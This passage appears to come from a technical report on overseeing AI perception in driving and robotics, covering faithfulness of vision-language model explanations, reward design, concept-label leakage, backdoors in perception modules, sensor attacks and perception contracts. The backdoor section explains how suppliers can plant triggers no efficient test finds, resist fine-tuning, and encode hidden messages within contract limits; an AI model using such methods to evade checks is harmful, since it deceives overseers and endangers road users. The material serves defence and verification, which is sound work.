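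*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to eight general-purpose models, using more than 5,000 pairs of photographs that differ by one object. For each pair, it measures how much the model's answer probabilities change and records whether the explanation mentions the object. If explanations reflect what drives the answers, they should mention the objects that affect the answers most, and the two measures should be strongly correlated.

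The correlations were weak. They averaged 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other when models reasoned before answering, and 0.303 and 0.264 when models answered before explaining. The higher correlations for explanations written after the answer are surprising, because only reasoning written before the answer can influence it.

Random variation may explain part of the difference. In a control on one model, the editor redrew each image without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, its answer probabilities still changed by 0.079 on average, compared with 0.138 when an object was removed. When it answered first, the average changes were 0.035 and 0.096. Reasoning first therefore seems to make answers less stable, which would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally honest.

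The models did much better on the same tests under a simpler score, which counts a failure only when removing an object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. Every model scored between 86% and 96%, mainly because the top answer rarely changed. An overseer given such a figure should ask how many answers changed and how often the explanation mentioned the object in those cases.

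Some models' reasoning includes pieces of the image as well as words. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that altering these visual steps hardly changed the models' answers, while altering the written steps changed them a lot. It attributes this to the training, which rewarded models for including visual steps in the right format, whether or not the steps were correct.

### Why rewarding the answer can reward bad perception

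Developers often train these models by rewarding correct final answers. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt scores +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a geometry problem 12 times and gets it right three times. After GRPO adjusts the rewards for the group's average and spread, each right attempt counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. If one of the right attempts misread a length in the diagram and a later mistake cancelled the error, the misreading also gets +1.7. An attempt that read the diagram perfectly but then made an arithmetic mistake gets −0.6, and training adjusts the vision encoder as if it had caused the mistake. Reasoning shortcuts, such as reporting a pedestrian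 as a red light, survive training in the same way.

One remedy is to reward perception separately. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026), the model writes out what it sees, and training rewards that description independently of the final answer. But both rewards can still change the same parts of the network. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, separated the parts as well:

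1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writes a checklist of questions about facts visible in each diagram, such as the length marked on side AB.
2. The model in training answers the checklist 12 times and, separately, attempts the problem 12 times.
3. A set of checklist answers earns a positive reward if more than 70% are right and a negative one otherwise. The reward is larger when the answers give stronger evidence of good or bad perception.
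4. The checklist reward changes only the vision encoder. The reward for final answers changes only the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder.

They compared several ways of training the encoder in a small model with 3 billion parameters. These are average scores on seven tests of mathematical and general reasoning:

| What trains the vision encoder | Average score |
|---|---|
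| Final answers | 35.2% |
| Nothing (encoder frozen) | 35.9% |
| Final answers and checklists | 36.1% |
| Checklists only | 37.2% |

Training the encoder on final answers gave slightly worse results than not training it. The differences are small, but a larger model also gained about 2 points when checklists replaced final answers.

Cho and colleagues then measured how closely the encoder's training signal followed the quality of perception. For each problem, they calculated the share of the 12 attempts with correct perception and the share of the 12 training signals that were positive. The correlation between these shares was 0.72 with the separate reward and 0.43 with GRPO.

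A higher figure is unsurprising because the separate reward comes from questions about perception. The figure is also affected by the mistakes of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, which judged whether each attempt showed correct perception. This judge compared each written solution with the diagram and marked perception as wrong if the text gave too little evidence, so it may have failed some attempts in which perception was correct.

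The improvement in perception was modest. On problems kept out of training, the model answered 7,084 of 11,316 checklist questions correctly (63%), compared with 61% for the best of three other methods. Geometry diagrams also suit this approach unusually well, because the facts are printed on the page. For a street scene, someone would have to decide which facts matter and find out whether they are true.

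Some evidence suggests that the choice of reward matters in driving too. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from, using questions about what causes a car's behaviour. Driving training lowered accuracy by 2 to 34 percentage points. Losses were smallest with rewards that graded answers to questions separately from the driving, and largest with rewards that tied the reasoning to familiar driving paths. With only four pairs, other differences in training could also explain this.

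### Separating perception from decisions in driving tests

A single driving score cannot show whether a model saw badly or reasoned badly. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, address this with 6,650 multiple-choice questions about road photographs, divided into questions about objects, the scene and the decision. People wrote the reference answers. The table gives the scores of the best model overall and the best open one:

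| Question | GPT-4.1 | Qwen, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Which object matters most to the decision? | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| What state is a given object in? | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| What are the weather and light like? | 92.5 | 77.2 |
| Are there special factors, such as roadworks? | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| What is the best action? | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| How safe is a given action? | 51.9 | 38.2 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well score higher. The more lasting finding is that the levels were only weakly linked. Within each model, correlations between scores on different tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so good perception did not reliably go with good decisions. The models may not have used what they perceived, or many perception errors may not have mattered to the decision, as in the driving data that Kaul and colleagues analysed.

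A test with 60 pairs of similar-looking scenes gives a clearer hint. If the right action is "stop" in one scene and "go" in the other, a model that answers "stop" to both is right half the time but never gets the whole pair right. Independent answers with the same accuracy would get a quarter of the pairs right. Nearly all the models got fewer pairs right than independent answers would have. This suggests that they reacted to the general look of a scene and missed the detail that should have decided the action, although the shortfall was statistically significant only for some smaller models.

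Tang and colleagues also sorted the faults in the written reasoning of two Qwen models. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by overlooked visual cues and invented objects or details. Some correct answers came with faulty reasoning, a mismatch that *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also reports for general-purpose models. Tang and colleagues trained a model to label such faults on a larger scale, but its labels exactly matched the reference labels in only 65% of cases. The model is therefore better suited to finding broad patterns than to judging a single decision.

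*CausalDriveBench* compares what models know about a scene with how well they drive. Its questions distinguish objects that currently affect the car, objects that soon could, and objects that are only visible. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models scored worse than guessing, partly because the scoring counts unreadable answers as wrong.

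Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions correlated at only −0.1 with error in the planned path, though with so few models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions, so an overseer should not treat good driving as evidence that a model understands the scene, or understanding as evidence that it drives well.

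### Feature labels supplied by models

Developers also use vision-language models to build systems with a fixed list of features. Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a vision-language model label the training images for a concept bottleneck. The finished system looks the same to an overseer as one trained on human labels, but what each feature means now depends on how the labelling model applied the feature's name.

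Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured the effect on three image datasets. They kept the original feature names, so that only the labels and the training methods differed. On bird photographs, 97% of Grounding DINO's labels were right by an averaged measure of precision. The best figures for the other two datasets were 69% for celebrity faces, from LLaVA, and 32% for computer-drawn shapes, from CLIP. Although the shapes were the simplest images, Debole and colleagues suspect that the models labelled them poorly because they look too unlike the photographs on which such models train.

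The cleanest comparison is between two similar bottleneck models, one trained on the original labels and one on labels from LLaVA. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a high leakage score is bad:

| Task | Labels | Answers | Features | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill shape | original | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Tell men from women | original | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
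| | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Identify birds | original | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

(The feature scores are described as AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, but several are far lower, so it is safer to use them only to rank the models.)

On the faces, the two models gave equally good answers, but the one with LLaVA's labels had worse features and more than twice the leakage. Another method, which trains on CLIP's similarity scores, scored 0.96 for its answers on the shapes but only 0.31 for its features, with leakage of 0.64. Developers who checked only the answers would have approved both the model with LLaVA's labels and the one trained on CLIP's scores.

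Labels from a model do not always increase leakage. On the birds, leakage was lower with LLaVA's labels than with the original ones, although the features were much worse. The leakage score measures only how much better the reported features predict the answer than the true ones do. Features can therefore be badly wrong and still score close to zero, so an overseer needs to check their accuracy as well as the leakage.

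The labelling models in these experiments are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But in the 2026 robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting the features still made a bottleneck model less accurate when a vision-language model had supplied the labels. Debole and colleagues suggest using a model's labels for the features it labels reliably and asking people to label the rest. To find out which features a model labels reliably, developers need some human labels for every feature, on the same kind of images that the system will process in use.

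## Deliberate tampering with the perception module

The failures described so far were accidental. Tests are much less informative when someone alters the perception module on purpose. An accidental fault usually affects some share of ordinary inputs, so a large enough test set will probably contain inputs that trigger it. But someone who plants a fault can restrict it to inputs that no test set contains.

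Such a planted fault is usually called a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger* chosen by the attacker, and then it gives the output the attacker wants. A perception module g with a backdoor could report pedestrians correctly in every test but report an empty road whenever the trigger appeared. The stop rule would then output "go", and the log would show a clear road.

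An attacker may have controlled the finished model, only its training data, or only what the sensors pick up on the road, and an inspector can rule out different things in each case.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own records. But the company may keep a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

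They prove that a supplier can do this in such a way that no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. The result has two versions, each for a different kind of tester.

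The first version hides the tampering from testers who can only query the model, and it applies to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model recognizes a trigger by checking for a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. The buyer's accuracy tests will therefore give practically the same result for both.

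Suppose guessing a trigger is as hard as guessing a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A tester who tried a billion inputs per second for a century would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ guesses and have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding the trigger. The theorem also rules out cleverer efficient searches.

This version does not hide the mechanism from someone who can read the weights (the model's learned numbers). She might notice that part of the network checks for something, and reject the model even though she couldn't find a trigger.

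The second version works against testers who see all the weights and the training data, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The developer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then detect the tampering.

Modern perception modules are usually deep networks in which training adjusts most or all of the layers, so the second version does not cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this version as a proof of concept. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in one of that version's two constructions, people without the key can find alterations that work better than the backdoor.

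Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to some deep networks, even against testers with unlimited computing power. However, these networks must have a fixed random first layer, and the later layers must meet strict conditions. The backdoor also has a different effect, making very different inputs produce almost the same output. Neither paper proves that a supplier could hide a backdoor in an ordinary deep perception module with visible weights, or offers a way to show that such a module has none.

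Inspectors can still run practical backdoor detectors. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers tested backdoor defences in 183 papers. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on small images of handwritten digits or everyday objects, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a harder collection of photographs. Researchers almost never tested them against attackers who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that the effectiveness of defences varied substantially with the setup. A clean result from one of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a car's perception module is safe.

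### When the attacker controls only the labels

Defenders are in a better position if the attacker could change only the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that training must then learn the trigger rule from examples, so it cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn that way. If training can learn the rule, so can a defender who repeats the procedure with as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

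In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But to reconstruct a backdoor, the defender needs inputs known to contain the trigger, and may get them only after an incident. The result also doesn't apply if the attacker could alter the weights or the random numbers used in training.

Concept bottleneck models have an additional set of labels to protect, the concept labels. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Guarding the Gate* that attackers can plant a backdoor by altering these labels in the training data. The model then gives the attacker's chosen answer when a particular combination of features appears, and otherwise behaves normally.

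In this case, the learned policy f contains the fault, and the trigger is visible in the reported features. *Birds look like cars* (2025) suggests that named features could make backdoors much easier to discover, because people can compare those features with the image. That seems plausible for a short decision tree, but less so for a weighted sum over more than 100 bird features. In tests on generated bird images, *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) found that bottleneck models resisted geometric changes better than ordinary networks did, but were more vulnerable to attacks aimed at the concepts.

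### Outvoting a tampered feature

Lai and colleagues propose a defence called ConceptGuard, which has three steps:

1. Sort the features into groups with similar descriptions.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on the answer.

If an attacker alters k features, they can affect at most k groups and change at most k votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give one to its rival, so the lead shrinks by at most 2k. The answer is therefore safe if:

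k ≤ (votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up) / 2

With four groups in full agreement, this covers at most two altered features, and with six groups at most three. (The rule for breaking ties can reduce these limits by one.) The experiments used far larger triggers:

| Data | Attack | Success without defence | Success with ConceptGuard | Features altered | Most the guarantee covers |
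|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 4 groups | basic | 44.7% | 11.6% | 20 | 2 |
| Birds, 4 groups | enhanced | 89.7% | 17.2% | 20 | 2 |
| Animals, 6 groups | basic | 48.2% | 13.7% | 17 | 3 |
| Animals, 6 groups | enhanced | 63.8% | 9.2% | 17 | 3 |

The defence clearly helped, but the guarantee does not explain why, since 20 altered features can reach all four groups. The benefit depended on the number of groups. With four groups on the animal data, the basic attack succeeded 48.8% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. With five, the enhanced attack succeeded 67.5% of the time. A defender who doesn't know the attack cannot measure which number of groups works best against it.

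Voting also suits some policies better than others. Many features help to identify a bird, so models that receive different groups of features can each make a reasonable guess. In the stop rule, only one feature indicates whether a pedestrian is in the road, so a model that doesn't receive it has no basis for a vote.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. One approach is to average the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added, which may disrupt a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that this can work if the defender knows how large an alteration the trigger requires. But an attacker who expects the noise can use a larger alteration.

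Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious supplier can make the model wrong for every input close to a chosen one, so averaging over nearby inputs only repeats the error. They instead query the model on random inputs from its whole input range. The supplier cannot make the model wrong on most of these without ruining its accuracy, which the buyer can check.

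A faulty addition program illustrates the idea. Suppose the program works with the numbers 0 to 99, starts again at 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums, including 37 + 45. The user can pick a random number, such as 20, and ask for 37 + 20 = 57, then 45 − 20 = 25, and finally 57 + 25 = 82. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, although the program always gets the original sum wrong.

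A similar method works for a model whose correct output is close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, runs the model on both, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the correct output for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median estimate, so that occasional corrupted outputs don't affect the result.

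However, extending the line magnifies small errors. To get an answer within δ (delta) of the correct one, the basic version requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input values. For an image with a million pixel values and a δ of 0.1, the model would have to be accurate to within 0.000000005. An improved version magnifies errors less.

The assumption about the correct output is a bigger obstacle, because whether a photograph contains a pedestrian is nowhere near a weighted sum of its pixels. The 2024 paper also covers polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, but these are more like readable policies than like perception. The results, which Goldwasser and colleagues call preliminary, do not yet provide a way to clean a camera-based perception module.

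### Corrupted sensor input on the road

An attacker with no access to the model may still be able to corrupt its sensor input, for example with false signals or objects placed near the road. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how the resulting errors pass from one module to the next. A false reading causes harm only if it persists through the later modules and changes how the vehicle moves.

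Several common design choices reduce the effect of these errors. When a system combines several sensors, an object that disappears from the lidar data may still appear in the camera images. Tracking software keeps following an object through an occasional missed detection, so an attacker usually has to hide the object for many frames in a row. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths an object's past movement before predicting its path and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving.

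Other steps amplify errors. Suppose false detections make a parked car appear to move half a metre sideways in half a second. The prediction module may estimate a sideways speed of 1 metre per second and predict that the car will move 3 metres in the next three seconds, possibly into the path of the approaching vehicle. An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can spread even further, because object detection, prediction and planning all use that estimate.

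Tracking can correct a detection error or reinforce it, depending on how long the error lasts. It bridges brief gaps in detection, but it can also make a false object that appears in most frames seem continuously present. The software at Tempe had the opposite weakness, because it discarded a person's past positions whenever her label changed.

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against systems that combine sensors. Many published success rates may therefore overstate the danger to vehicles that use these systems. But some attacks have deceived cameras and lidar together, so combining sensors is not a proven defence. The consequences also depend on the situation, since a misread sign or a delayed detection causes a crash only in particular circumstances, although a false object directly ahead can cause braking almost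 anywhere.

An overseer can check for many of these protections without understanding g, by asking whether one sensor's reading can override another's, how many missed frames the tracker tolerates, and what happens when a label changes. She learns less about a backdoor this way, because a supplier who controls the module that combines the sensors can tamper with the combined result.

### Buying a perception module from a third party

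In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a backdoor. How much a buyer can do about it depends on what the supplier provides:

| What the supplier provides | What the buyer can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A model that the buyer can only query | measure its accuracy | any such model could have a trigger that no efficient test finds |
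| A model with its weights | also run backdoor detectors | a clean result does not prove that there is no backdoor |
| Labelled data | train the model, and reconstruct a trigger rule from examples | the buyer may have no examples of the trigger |
| Computing power only | supply the data, procedure and random numbers, and require proof of correct training | the buyer's own data may contain tampered labels |

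Training a purchased model further may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can convert any neural network into an equivalent one that ordinary further training does not change. A buyer who monitored the weights would notice that none of them changed and would have good reason to reject the model.

Proof that the module was trained correctly has to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the procedure, because tampering with the random numbers alone can compromise the module. This proof takes considerably more work than the training. It is also much harder to use when the buyer needs the supplier's expertise, because the buyer then has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

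A second perception module from an unconnected supplier may be the most practical protection against the most dangerous errors. If the car stops whenever either module reports a pedestrian, a backdoor in one module cannot hide a pedestrian unless the other module also misses them. The car will make more unnecessary stops, and either supplier could cause them deliberately. The overseer can read the policy to decide which features justify the extra stops. Even if the overseer has proved the policy safe for any perception error within a stated limit, the second module is still needed, because a trigger can push the error past that limit.

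## Contracts that bound perception error

Engineers call such a limit a *perception contract*. It specifies which reports the perception module may give for each true state of the world, and engineers choose it so that the system stays safe under any permitted report. They then need to assume only that the reported features are within the limit, rather than that they are true, and a real perception module is more likely to meet this weaker assumption.

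### Conformance and correctness

Let s be the true state, M(s) the set of reports that the contract permits in that state, and R a set of safe states that the system should never leave. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, divide the safety argument into two tasks, one for each condition of the contract (∈ means "is in"):

- *Conformance:* in every state in R, and under all the conditions e that the contract covers, perception gives a permitted report: g(sensor(s, e)) ∈ M(s).
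- *Correctness:* from every state in R, every permitted report leads to another state in R: dynamics(s, f(ĉ)) ∈ R for every ĉ in M(s).

Together, the two conditions prove safety one step at a time. The system starts in R. Conformance ensures that its first report is permitted, so correctness ensures that its next state is also in R. The same argument applies at every later step.

Loosening M makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. If M permits every possible report, any perception module conforms, but the policy will rarely be safe. If M permits only the exact truth, safety is much easier to prove, but no real module conforms. A useful contract lies between these extremes.

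### A car that needs 40 metres to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Its policy brakes whenever the reported distance is 50 metres or less. The car checks the reported distance every 0.1 seconds and travels 2 metres between checks.

The car is safe if perception never overstates the distance by more than 8 metres. When the true distance is 42 metres or less, the reported distance is then at most 50 metres, so the car brakes. Because the car travels at most 2 metres between checks, it still has more than 40 metres left when it starts to brake. The 50-metre threshold therefore allows 40 metres for stopping, 2 for the control step and 8 for perception error.

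| What perception does | Within the limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors of up to 3 metres | yes | the car stops in time |
| Reports every distance 8 metres too long | yes | the car stops in time |
| Reports every distance 20% too long | no, the error is 8.4 metres at 42 metres | the car may hit the obstacle at up to 1.8 m/s |
| Reports every distance 20% too short | yes | the car stops about 20 metres early |
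| Misses the obstacle | no | the car does not brake |

The contract limits error in only one direction. A module that constantly reported an obstacle just ahead would satisfy the contract, but the car would never move. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement that the system be useful.

The fixed limit of 8 metres is also stricter than necessary close to the obstacle. When the obstacle is 20 metres away, perception could overstate the distance by 30 metres and the car would still brake. For this reason, contracts usually let the limit vary with the state.

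A missed obstacle breaks any limit on distance error, because perception then outputs no distance. Engineers can allow for a few misses by making the car brake earlier. The car gets at most 2 metres closer to the obstacle in each step without braking, so a braking threshold of 60 metres would allow for five missed steps as well as the 8-metre error. But Kaul and colleagues found a 16-second run of misses in a recorded drive, and allowing for that would require the car to start braking 370 metres away.

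The contract also depends on the dynamics. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. That leaves no allowance for perception error, and this policy would be unsafe even with perfect perception.

An overseer can work all this out by hand because the policy is a single threshold. This is a strong argument for readable policies, since she can use f to calculate how accurate g needs to be.

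### Fitting a contract to data

For more complicated systems, engineers build the contract from data:

1. Choose R, and show that the policy keeps the system inside it when perception is perfect.
2. Record pairs of true values and reports in many states and conditions.
3. Fit M to these pairs, usually as a typical report for each true value and a radius around it.
4. Check whether any permitted report could take the system out of R.
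5. If one could, divide the states more finely or exclude difficult conditions, then fit M again.

The typical report in step 3 need not equal the true value. If perception usually reports 3 metres too much, the contract can allow for that bias instead of using a larger radius.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) bounded the perception error for a simulated lane-keeping electric car. A neural network, LaneNet, estimated the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. They divided the possible positions and angles into up to 160 cells. For each cell, they calculated the largest radius the set of permitted estimates could have without any of them making the car's tracking error (a combined measure of its distance and angle errors) grow from one step to the next. They then confirmed the result by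 running a program checker on the code for the controller and the car's motion.

This approach makes the contract correct by design, and conformance is then the share of real reports that fall within the radius. In the finest division, several cells reached over 90%, but others did far worse, especially those where the car was near the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead. This follows from the requirement, because when the tracking error is zero, almost any wrong report makes it grow, so the permitted radius shrinks to almost nothing.

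Astorga and colleagues point out that if a vehicle only has to stay in its lane, perception can make larger errors in the middle of the lane than at its edge. Low conformance can therefore mean that the requirement was too strict, and an overseer should check for this before blaming perception.

She can often read the contract too. Astorga and colleagues use a decision-tree learner to build theirs as logical formulas. A checking program searches for a permitted report that would take the system out of R. If it finds one, the learner uses that counterexample to revise the formula. They applied this method to lane keeping and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops.

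### Automated landing and the low sun

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to approach a runway. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and angle. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres out and 120 metres up, and must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

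Hsieh and colleagues had set the radius by what was safe. Li and colleagues set it by what perception actually did, making it large enough to cover just over 90% of the recorded reports. Their program then calculated everywhere the aircraft could go if perception gave any permitted report at every step, with three possible outcomes:

- If the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes, the program accepted the contract.
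- If it was certain to be outside them at some moment, the program returned the starting positions as a counterexample.
- If it might leave them, the program split the starting positions into smaller groups, removed lighting conditions in which perception was inaccurate, and fitted M again.

After 12 rounds, the program had found a contract and a map of acceptable lighting. When the surrounding light was close to normal and the sun was at an angle of roughly 14 to 23 degrees, glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. In much dimmer surroundings, the same sun angle helped because the sun made up for the missing light. An overseer who asked only for good light would have allowed the first case and excluded the second.

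Li and colleagues also built a contract for a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and darkness. They tested both systems with random flights:

| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports within the contract, in the data used to build it | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Reports within the contract, during test flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
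| Unsafe flights in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contracts clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But the proof of safety requires every report to satisfy the contract, and many did not. One of the 30 landings left the region the program had calculated, although it stayed inside the boxes. So the main evidence that the real perception code lands safely is the 30 successful flights, which cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

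The flights were safe despite these violations because a contract allows for the worst case, and a single bad report often does no harm if the next one is better. Violations are therefore useful as early warnings. Astorga and colleagues note that checking perception against its contract is a stricter test than checking whether the vehicle stayed safe. A car may overstate a distance by 12 metres and still stop in time because it is driving slowly. The error would appear in a comparison with the contract but not in the car's safety record. This comparison requires the true distance, which engineers can measure on a test track with extra sensors.

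The follow-up, *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), uses a stronger contract that also ensures the system settles towards its target.

### From a report back to the true state

A running system does not know the true state, so it cannot look up which reports the contract permits. It can use the contract in reverse, by asking which true states could have led to the report it received. This set is the *preimage* of the report:

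M⁻¹(ĉ) = {s : ĉ ∈ M(s)}

In the braking example, a report of 55 metres means the obstacle is at least 47 metres away. If fog increased the possible overstatement to 20 metres, the obstacle could be only 35 metres away with the same report, and the car should already be braking.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested this idea on a real quadcopter. They trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to convert each estimate of a landing pad's position into a region that should contain the pad. Training penalized regions that missed the pad and regions that were too large, since a region covering the whole room would always contain the pad but be useless for landing. The quadcopter landed only if the region was small enough to fit inside the target area. Otherwise, it moved closer and measured again.

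The quadcopter landed safely in all 10 runs. When it followed the same procedure but treated every report as correct, it failed in 9 of 10. This demonstrates the method convincingly, but the perception task was easy. The pad carried a printed marker similar to a QR code, which standard software located without a neural network. Most of the error arose because the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter were not synchronized.

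The learned contract was also fragile. Under the training conditions, the region missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay in the camera images, the miss rate rose in stages to 11.05%, even though the camera, marker and software were the same.

### Correcting perception while driving

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use preimages to correct perception in simulated cruise control. A car has to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the car ahead. At each step, the correction works like this:

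1. The perception module reports the distance to the car ahead, the distance from the lane centre and the angle to the lane.
2. A second network generates many true states that could have led to this report. Its answers vary more when it is less certain.
3. The system picks the riskiest of these states, such as the one closest to the car ahead or to the edge of the lane.
4. The controller acts as if that state were the true one.

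Miao and colleagues combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers to make 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception module, it was unsafe in all 45 scenarios with bad weather and no others. They deliberately chose five kinds of extreme weather, so this is not a normal failure rate. The correction made 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) safe. In those 33, the car took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so it was not simply driving very slowly.

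These results are older than the paper's date suggests. *Safe autonomy* (Miao, 2024), a master's thesis from April 2024, already reports the 73% figure, and the detector that found the car ahead dates from 2023. A newer detector might fail in fewer scenarios, leaving less for the correction to repair.

Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to conformance, because the generated states did not always include the true one. On data kept out of training, they included it 91.2% of the time. But the policy seems to matter too, since the results for the three steering controllers were very different:

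| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which uses distance and angle errors | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified geometric steering | 15 | 15 |

All three had the same perception module and correction network. The controllers may have steered the car into different situations, some of which the correction network handled badly, or some controllers may have coped better with a wrong correction.

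The proof behind the method also assumes that an action safe in the riskiest state is also safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, because braking hard enough for a car 30 metres ahead is also enough for one 40 metres ahead. It is doubtful for steering, because a sharp right turn may keep a car at the left edge of its lane from leaving it, but would take a car near the right edge out of the lane.

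### Protection against the worst case

Correctness covers every report that M permits, whatever caused the error, so a contract is much stronger than an average accuracy figure. In the braking example, ten consecutive 8-metre overstatements are as harmless as one, because the proof holds at each step from every state in R. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) similarly checks whether a controller stays safe under the most harmful sequence of perception errors and outside disturbances.

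The same protection applies to leaked information and deliberate tampering, as long as the reports stay within the limit. Suppose a supplier secretly designs g to add 7 metres to every motorcycle's reported distance. The car will brake later for motorcycles than for other vehicles, but it will still stop in time. A backdoor that hides motorcycles exceeds the limit, and conformance tests may never include its trigger.

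This protection covers only the proven property. The car in this example would stop about 7 metres closer to motorcycles than to other vehicles, which the contract allows. The perception module could also encode a hidden message in the last digit of every distance without breaking the contract.

Features with the wrong meanings can satisfy a contract too. For the stop rule, a contract only has to ensure that the car stops for a pedestrian, a red light or both. All 27 mappings counted earlier therefore satisfy it, including those that report pedestrians as red lights.

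A module that has learned one of those mappings would still be dangerous in the ambulance described earlier. Engineers need a new contract whenever they change the policy, because M depends on f. An overseer who approves a policy change should ask whether anyone has recalculated the contract and retested perception against it.

### Why engineers test conformance instead of proving it

Engineers can prove correctness because they have equations or code for f and the dynamics, but they have no such description of how the camera image depends on the world. Astorga and colleagues conclude that conformance cannot be formally proved, because no formal specification defines which images correspond to which true states. Hsieh and colleagues similarly argue that lanes are hard to define in pixel values, even though it is easy to require that a car stay in one.

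Some recent work does prove facts about perception, but only for a model of the images:

- *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts with a three-dimensional scene model, which software can learn from photographs. It calculates upper and lower bounds for each pixel over all the images that a camera could record from a range of positions.
- *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) combines pixel bounds with a calculation of where the system can go. Its tests are simple simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart.
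- *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces real observations with the output of a learned model, then calculates bounds on every state the system could reach.

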